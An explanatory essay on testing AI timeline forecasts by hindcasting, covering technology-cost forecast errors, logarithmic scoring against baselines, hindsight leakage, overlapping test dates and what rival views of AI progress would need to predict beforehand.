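An AI hindcast usually gives only a few comparisons with the historical record, and a model can do well on those by luck. Researchers who study technology costs can avoid this problem by running the same forecasting method on many technologies and seeing how large its errors usually are.

Farmer and Lafond collected cost records for 66 technologies and kept the 53, from transistors to beer, whose costs had clearly fallen. They forecast later costs from every possible date in each record, using the rule from the memory-device example, which extends the average change over the previous five years. This gave 8,212 forecasts, of which they used the 6,391 that reached no more than 20 years ahead.

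They then estimated how large the errors should be if their model was right by making the same forecasts on many simulated cost records with the same lengths, trends and volatility as the real ones. The simplest version of the model treats each year's shock as independent of the last. They rejected it because the real squared errors were about twice as large as it predicted. A version in which part of each shock carries over into the next year fitted well. Between 16% and 21% of the simulated datasets were further from the predicted distribution than the real data, depending on the measure.

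They chose the size of the carry-over to match the errors, which gave this version an advantage. When they estimated the carry-over from the cost records instead, the model failed the test. Still, one number had to match the errors at 20 horizons, which would be hard to do by luck.

Hindsight also affected the sample. Farmer and Lafond used each technology's whole record to decide whether it was improving, so they left out nuclear power, whose cost rose. A forecaster in the past would not have known to leave it out. Their results held up when they dropped a random half of the 53 technologies, but that doesn't show how well the rule would have forecast the 13 they had already excluded.

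The thousands of forecasts also amount to far fewer separate tests, because forecasts for the same technology made from, say, 1960 and 1961 use most of the same past data and are checked against nearly all the same later data. With a five-year window, a record of T years yields (T − 6)(T − 5)/2 forecasts, so the 79-year record for American milk alone supplies 2,701 of the 8,212. Farmer and Lafond allowed for the overlap by building it into their simulations, and they found much the same result when they gave each technology equal weight.

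The follow-up study, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, predicted cost from cumulative production for 51 of the technologies. Even with the true later production figures, its errors were only slightly smaller than those of a simple time trend. Production of most goods grows at a fairly steady rate, so cumulative production adds little information beyond the date.

While AI training compute grows steadily, a model that predicts progress from compute will make nearly the same forecasts as a straight-line trend over time, so a hindcast can't show which is right. Their forecasts diverge only when the growth rate of compute changes.

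AI also lacks the many separate histories that made the cost studies possible. Image recognition, speech and Go all improved with the same chips and many of the same methods, so they are effectively one history, which is too little to show how large a normal error is.

### Scoring against a baseline

Many models give probabilities, so a hindcast needs a way to score them. The logarithmic score of a forecast is −log₂(p), where p is the probability it gave to what happened, and lower scores are better. A forecast that gave the outcome a 50% probability scores 1 bit, and one that gave it 25% scores 2 bits.

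Du (2020) argues in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* that a single score means very little without a reference forecast. Under the logarithmic score, a forecast that scores one bit better than another gave the outcome twice the probability. Du also notes that this is the only score consistent with Bayesian inference, the standard method for updating beliefs on evidence. A one-bit lead therefore doubles the odds on a model relative to the other, provided the test is fair.

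The table is an illustrative calculation, not a published hindcast. The target is the training compute of Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. That compute is between 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP. The first two rows use the 2016 reruns of Cotra's model. The others start from Neural Architecture Search (November 2016, roughly 2×10^21 FLOP) and extend a trend for 104 months. Every forecast has the same assumed error, a standard deviation of one power of ten, which gives it about a two-thirds chance of being within a factor of ten of the true value.

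| Forecast from 2016 | Central forecast (FLOP) | Probability of 10^26 to 10^27 | Score (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's model, slow chips | 5×10^25 | 29% | 1.8 |
| Cotra's model, fast chips | 1.2×10^27 | 33% | 1.6 |
| Recent trend, doubling every 5.3 months | 1.6×10^27 | 31% | 1.7 |
| Pre-2010 trend, doubling every 21.3 months | 6×10^22 | 0.06% | 10.7 |

Cotra's model gave the outcome roughly 500 times the probability that the pre-2010 trend did, an advantage of about 9 bits. Compared with the recent trend, one version of the model is 0.1 bits better and the other is 0.1 bits worse. The recent trend is the fair baseline because anyone compiling the data could have seen it by late 2016, and the model does almost no better than that trend.

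The analyst has to choose both the baseline and the model in advance. Someone who measured the trend from only AlexNet and Neural Architecture Search would have found a doubling every four months. A forecast based on that trend assigns less than 2% probability to the correct range, and Cotra's model scores about 4 bits better.

This score penalizes overconfidence heavily. With a stated error of only a tenth of a power of ten, the slow-chip forecast would have scored 9.6 bits instead of 1.8. A forecast that gives zero probability to what happens gets an infinite penalty, as *A generalisation of the signal-to-noise ratio using proper scoring rules* (2025) points out. The Brier score penalizes overconfidence less, which matters for unlikely events. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) shows that, on average, it prefers a forecast of zero to any forecast more than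 twice the true probability. If an event has a 2% chance, a forecaster who calls it impossible will on average score better than one who says 5%.

Some studies instead report a skill score, which is the share of the baseline's error that the model removes. *Long-run evolution of the global economy* (2016) reports one for a hindcast of the world economy from 1960. The model predicted growth of 2.8% a year for the first decade of this century, and actual growth was 2.6%. The baseline, which continued the 1950s rate, gave 4.0%. The paper reports a skill of 91%, although the rounded figures give 86%. If the baseline had been 3.0%, the same prediction would have had a skill of 50%. There is also only one world economy, so a reader can't tell how often a poor model would have done as well.

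Percentages of this kind don't work for the logarithmic score. *Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons* (2026) explains that such percentages require an average score above zero, which the logarithmic score doesn't guarantee for continuous quantities. Analysts who use the logarithmic score should report the score difference in bits.

### Scoring a date that hasn't arrived

Transformative AI hasn't arrived, but an analyst can still score the part of a forecast of its arrival date that covers the time already passed. If the forecaster gave probability F to arrival by now, the score is −log₂(1 − F).

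A convenient baseline is a forecaster who follows Platt's law and always puts the median arrival of AI thirty years ahead. If the chance of arrival is the same every year, this forecaster's prediction from the end of 2010 gives a 71% chance that AI has not arrived by the end of 2025, for a log score of 0.5 bits, where lower is better. A rival with a sixty-year median gives 84% and scores 0.25 bits. The rival will keep the better score for as long as AI doesn't arrive. But if AI arrives in 2030, the thirty-year forecaster will have the better score, having given that year a probability of about 1.5%, compared with the rival's 0.9%.

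In *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026) found similar reversals. They simulated 10,000 products that fail at random times and five forecasters whose relative skill was partly known in advance. One pair of forecasters swapped ranks when the scoring date moved from six months to twelve.

They also scored the forecasts on only the products that had failed within four months, about 21% of the total. A forecaster who consistently predicted failure too early then beat one who had the same information and used it correctly. An analyst who scores AI forecasts only on milestones already reached would make the same mistake and favour people who expect everything soon.

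Taggart and colleagues show that an analyst can fairly score a forecast's median date before the event happens, but that no such method exists for an average date. The rerun of Davidson's model gives a headline date of 2030, which is an average over scenarios, so nobody can score it fairly until AI arrives.

### What a pass is worth

Suppose a sound model, one that captures what drives AI progress, passes a hindcast 80% of the time, and an unsound one passes 20% of the time by luck. A pass then multiplies the odds that the model is sound by 80/20, or 4. Someone who started at even odds should now be 80% confident that it is sound.

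Unsound models are more likely to pass a hindcast if later knowledge leaks in through the data, the parameters or the form of the model. If sound models pass 80% of the time and leakage lets unsound ones pass 70% of the time, a pass multiplies the odds that a model is sound by only 80/70, or about 1.1, which raises a 50% probability to 53%. Leakage may also help sound models pass, which is the assumption in the last row.

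| Assumption | Sound model passes | Unsound model passes | A pass multiplies the odds by | A failure multiplies them by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No leakage | 80% | 20% | 4 | 0.25 |
| Leakage helps unsound models | 80% | 70% | 1.1 | 0.67 |
| Leakage helps both | 95% | 70% | 1.4 | 0.17 |

In the last row, a failure is stronger evidence than it would be without leakage, because a sound model that had help from hindsight should rarely fail.

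These pass rates are made up, and nobody has measured the real ones for AI hindcasts. Tests of AI forecasters suggest that leakage is common and hard to remove completely. In *FinForesight*, models scored higher on historical questions than on questions from after their training cutoffs in 25 of 27 comparisons. In a smaller comparison with live forecasts, limiting the models to data available at the time cut the gap between backtested and live scores by about half, and further filtering brought the total reduction to about 76%.

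### Why three vantage dates are not three tests

An analyst might run a model from 2010, 2013 and 2016 and find that it passes each time. If one pass multiplies the odds by 4, three independent passes would multiply them by 64. But all three runs are scored against the same record after 2016. If they always passed or failed together, three passes would multiply the odds by only 4. If there were a 50% chance that they pass or fail together and a 50% chance that they are independent, three passes would multiply the odds by about 6.3.

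Farmer and Lafond's simplest model gives another way to estimate the overlap. Its forecast errors are sums of yearly shocks, so runs that start in 2010, 2013 and 2016 and end in 2025 all include the nine years of shocks after 2016. If the forecaster knew the true growth rate, the errors from the 2010 and 2016 runs would have a correlation of √(9/15), or 0.77. Averaging the errors of all three runs would give the analyst about as much information as 1.1 independent runs. This calculation leaves out the analyst's own hindsight, which is also the same in each run.

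Shorter forecasts overlap less. Runs from 2010 to 2013, 2013 to 2016 and 2016 to 2019 share no future years, so they come closer to being three separate tests. However, Paleka and colleagues warn that success over short periods may not carry over to longer ones. A model that forecasts well three years ahead may be no use for forecasting 25 years ahead, which is what timeline models are meant to do.

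### What a failure counts against

A model run from 2010 using the compute trend visible at the time would fail badly. Extending the trend fitted to systems through 2011 gives about 10^18 FLOP by mid-2025, while Grok 4 used 5×10^26 FLOP. Part of the gap exists because the trend describes typical systems and Grok 4 is one of the largest, but most comes from the much faster growth that began around 2010.

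A hindcast could fail because its compute projections were wrong, because the model was wrong, or because nobody can forecast the dates of AI milestones. A conditional hindcast, which gives the model the true later compute, helps to show whether the error came from the projections or the model.

Without that second run, the failure is almost no evidence about whether the model is sound. Once compute growth had changed, any model that relied on the old trend had a close to 100% chance of missing, whether it was sound or not.

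It does provide some evidence about long-range forecasts. Suppose one person thinks that a change this large happens in 5% of fifteen-year periods, and another thinks it happens in 50%. Observing one such change in a fifteen-year period multiplies the odds of the second view relative to the first by ten. Farmer and Lafond's records also contain changes of trend, which were not large or common enough to ruin their forecasts. But those were forecasts of costs, and a forecaster who applied their error range to training compute would be assuming that developers' budgets are as steady as chemical prices.

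Someone could defend the 2010 model by saying that the change was a one-off and the model works in normal times. This is reasonable only if they also estimate how often such changes happen and widen the forecast to allow for them. A forecast for 2050 made today covers more years than the 2010 run did, so such a change has more time to occur.

### What each side would have to predict

People who disagree about AI timelines often agree about what happened between 2010 and 2025. A hindcast can distinguish between their views only if those views imply different results, and people on each side have to state the results they expect before anyone runs it.

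| View | Prediction to state beforehand | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Compute drives AI progress | Given the true later compute, the model beats a line through time by a stated number of bits | It does no better than the line when compute growth changes |
| AI progress follows a steady trend over time | Scores keep rising at the same rate when compute growth changes | Scores speed up or slow down with compute |
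| Nobody can usefully forecast AI from such trends | Analysts who use only dated sources and fix their plans early choose different trends and rarely beat the baseline | Most of them choose the same trend, and it beats the baseline |
| AI will greatly speed up its own development | Research speeds up by a stated amount once AI can do a stated share of the work | AI does that share and research doesn't speed up |

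For the compute view, the analyst also has to measure algorithmic progress on tasks that aren't used for scoring.

Yudkowsky, who holds something like the third view, would have to say how often he expects unsound models to pass. If he says 20%, and Cotra's defenders say a sound model passes 80% of the time, both sides can learn from the result. If he says 70%, because anyone designing the test already knows how AI turned out, a pass should barely change his view. That would be consistent, but he couldn't then treat a failure as strong evidence either, unless he also thinks leakage makes sound models pass nearly every time.

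No hindcast from 2010 or 2016 can test the last view in the table, because the feedback in Davidson's model starts only once AI can do some of the work. To test it, its supporters and critics would have to make predictions about the years when AI does a measurable share of AI research.
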